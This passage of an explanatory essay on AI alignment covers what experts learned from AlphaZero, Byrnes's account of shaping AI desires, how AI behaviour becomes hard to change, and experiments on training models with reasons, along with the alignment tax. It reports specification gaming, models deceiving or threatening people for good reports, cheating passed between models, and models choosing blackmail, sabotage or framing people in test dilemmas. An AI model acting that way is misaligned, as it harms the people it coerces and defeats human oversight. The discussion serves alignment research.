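The percentages imply 12 or 16 puzzles per test, so the group went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The fourth player improved by one puzzle. All four studied AlphaZero's solutions, so the experiment can't show how much they would have improved by practising on other hard puzzles, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The experiment is fair evidence that experts can learn something from a model's internal features, but it doesn't reliably measure how much they learn.

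Some of AlphaZero's ideas contradict what chess players learn from books. In one position, it planned to advance a pawn in front of its own king, a plan that one grandmaster called "not natural". Schut and colleagues suggest that human principles, such as bringing the king to safety, limit which ideas players consider. A selector that followed those principles might have rejected the training updates that led to this plan, but nobody has tested this by training a chess program with one.

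AlphaZero was trained toward a fixed and very narrow target, the result of the game, yet it learned ideas that were new to some of the world's best players. A model trained toward a fixed target can therefore still have something new to teach. AlphaZero's target left open how it won. A filter on lessons restricts the means, so it is more likely to remove something people could have learned. Developers could filter tightly for an assistant's manners and loosely for scientific knowledge, but they would first have to tell the two apart inside one network.

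### Shaping an AI's desires too little or too much

The choice between tight and loose specification also applies to what an AI wants. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, considers a future AI that learns somewhat as a brain does. It learns how the world works through one process and what to want through another, which gradually brings its desires closer to a reward. A person would find out where a restaurant is through the first process and acquire a taste for its food through the second.

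Too much shaping is dangerous because no reward captures exactly what its designers mean. Let x1 in the thermometer model stand for whether people are helped and x2 for whether they report being helped, and suppose the reward depends on the reports. As long as the reports are honest, x1 and x2 are equal, and training moves the weights from (0, 0) to (1/2, 1/2). Once the AI can get good reports by deceiving or threatening people, x1 and x2 no longer always match. Further training then moves the weights to (0, 1), where the AI values only the reports. Researchers call this *specification gaming*.

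Designers could stop changing the AI's desires before that happens. But in the example, the weights would stay at (1/2, 1/2), which still gives the reports half the value. Byrnes doubts that good timing can solve the problem, because an AI may learn the wrong desire first. A desire not to get caught lying is probably no harder to learn than a desire to be honest, and it is more directly connected to people's reactions.

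Byrnes therefore looks at ways to stop some changes in what an AI wants and allow others. Designers might locate a concept such as human flourishing in the AI's network and make it a permanent desire. An AI might also avoid experiences that would change what it wants, as a person might refuse to try cigarettes. A third approach is a reward that depends on the AI's thoughts as well as its actions. Byrnes thinks human compassion works partly like this, since people learn it from others who are present and don't unlearn it when those people are away.

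Shaping an AI too little is also risky. The desires it ends up with may depend on accidents, such as the order of its experiences. Byrnes worries more that concepts like "flourishing" and "helpfulness" are bundles of associations that normally go together but may separate in new circumstances. An AI with a frozen concept and no human social instincts would then lack the moral reactions that a person could consult, and might extend the concept in a way people would find plainly wrong.

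Some critics reply that language models already judge unfamiliar moral cases much as people do. Byrnes answers that these cases are less unfamiliar than they seem, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. This disagreement is hard to settle by experiment, because a test case people can describe in advance may already resemble something in the training data.

Byrnes thinks an AI with limited changes to its desires could still be very capable, because it would continue to learn about the world. Desires and knowledge are less separate in today's language models. Training that seems to concern a skill can also change something like character, as emergent misalignment shows. Premise 3 is that later training cannot easily restore what was lost. When this premise is applied to values, resistance to later training protects bad values as much as good ones.

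### Why chosen behaviour becomes hard to change

Developers describe their current choices as provisional. OpenAI intends its published description of model behaviour to apply up to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects its own to change in important ways. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* gives four reasons why the resulting behaviour may last much longer than that.

Behaviour can pass from one model to the next through training data, since developers train new models partly on text that earlier ones wrote. In one experiment that Forethought describes, researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on its tasks. They then trained a second model on the first one's reasoning, leaving out the original instruction and every attempt in which the first model cheated. The second model still picked up the tendency to cheat.

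The other reasons concern people. A company has to get many teams to agree before it rewrites its guidance, and it knows the faults of a behaviour tested in billions of conversations better than those of a new one. Users get used to a model's habits, and other companies write software that relies on them, such as its refusal to help with obvious harm. The public may also come to expect standards such as political impartiality, which would make them harder to abandon, and that would mostly be a good thing.

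Forethought doesn't measure how strong any of these forces is, and expects developers to overcome the first fairly easily when a behaviour is narrow and noticeable. The argument still adds to premise 3, because a company might need only a little fine-tuning to change its model but years to change the agreements, software and expectations that have developed around it.

Forethought therefore recommends that companies prepare alternatives early by writing different guidance, building training data and tests for it, and trying it on internal models. It also recommends particular care when a model gains a new ability and no habits have formed yet. A current example is agents that deal with people other than their users, because it isn't settled how honest they should be with those people. Preparing alternatives responds to premise 4 because it lets designers keep several options open without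 having to predict which one they will need.

### Training on cases and training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about how to specify good behaviour. It reports experiments at Anthropic that tested models in fictional dilemmas where they could pursue their goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of these tests.

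The researchers first tried the most direct remedy, generating thousands of similar dilemmas and training the model on the answers in which it behaved well. They then produced better answers by giving the model instructions about values while it wrote, and removed the instructions before training. These answers usually explained why the unethical option was wrong. Finally, they tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

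| Training data | Tokens (millions) | Unethical choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 | about 3 |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users | 3 | about 1 |

The advice data worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size made up of dilemmas like those in the test, even though the advice data never had the model act in such dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did best on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Training on test-like cases reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without making it much smaller.

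Underspecification explains the pattern well. Every good answer in the first dataset fits both "don't blackmail anyone in a story about an AI that is about to be shut down" and "don't coerce people". The two rules differ only in situations that the dataset leaves out, and an explanation of why blackmail is wrong favours the second. Training on reasons therefore specifies more than training on examples does, but it restricts the principle behind an action and leaves the action itself open.

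The experiments don't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of whatever else makes an answer good. In the last step of producing the advice data, a model rewrote each response to fit the company's principles more closely. Without this step, unethical choices rose from about 1% to 19%. The rewriting may have improved the reasoning, the advice itself, or both. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

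The researchers also trained models on documents about the principles in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these texts cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, with a smaller model, the benefit of these documents persisted through reinforcement learning. When the researchers made ordinary safety conversations more varied by adding descriptions of software tools, models improved faster on the dilemmas, even though no conversation required a tool.

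*Broadening the training set for alignment* makes a related recommendation, that developers train models on a broad range of cases, including borderline ones. It compares moral judgment to recognising forks, where a network that has seen forks with three, four and five tines may fail on one with two or six. For alignment, the essay suggests including decisions about whether to escape human control or reinterpret one's goals. It gives no experiments on these decisions, and it warns that lessons about goals may not last if the rest of a model's training contradicts them. Its advice resembles the image studies' finding that finer labels help when their details are meaningful.

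Anthropic's released models show the same contrast. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the test-like dilemmas, almost stopped choosing blackmail. But it still misbehaved much more often in situations far from its training than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes further failures in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. The advice data did improve behavior broadly, but developers can't assume that a new dataset will do the same.

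A target made of principles is still fixed before training, but under premise 4 it requires less of designers than a list of approved actions does. They don't have to foresee every situation, as long as they choose reasons that will still apply in the ones they missed.

### Measuring the alignment tax

The *alignment tax* is the capability a model loses through safety training. Prasad and colleagues measured it by giving Gemma the same ten tests before and after its training to reduce hallucinations. The table shows the scores on six of those tests, in percent. The last column gives previously published scores for the original model.

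| Test | Before training | After training | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 69.2 | 67.2 | 71.9 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 26.3 | 27.3 | – |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 72.3 | 73.0 | 94.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 23.3 | 23.0 | 83.8 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 55.4 | 55.2 | 85.7 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 83.8 | 83.6 | – |

The average over all ten tests was 63.4% both before and after training, so this measure shows no overall loss. Goodfire reports no degradation on standard tests, and most of the differences are small enough to be noise. The two-point drop on MMLU is probably real, because that test has about 14,000 questions. The mathematics and reasoning scores are hard to interpret. In the researchers' setup, the original model scored so far below its ability on MATH that the test could have missed a substantial loss.

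The loss in performance from other methods has ranged from none to large. Filtering out documents about biological threats lowered MMLU scores by less than 2 points, while steering toward honesty lowered them by up to 16. In reinforcement learning, a steering vector against malice stopped a small model from improving, but inoculation prompting didn't. It is misleading to speak of a single alignment tax, because the way developers enforce a behaviour can matter as much as which behaviour they choose.

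The results with reasons and advice concern misbehaviour, so they don't show how much that training reduces a model's capabilities. The reduction may well be small, since 3 million tokens of advice were enough. But benchmark scores before and after training measure only what a model can already do. To test whether alignment training also slows later learning, researchers would have to teach something new to copies with and without it, and none of these studies of reasons, advice or hallucinations did that.
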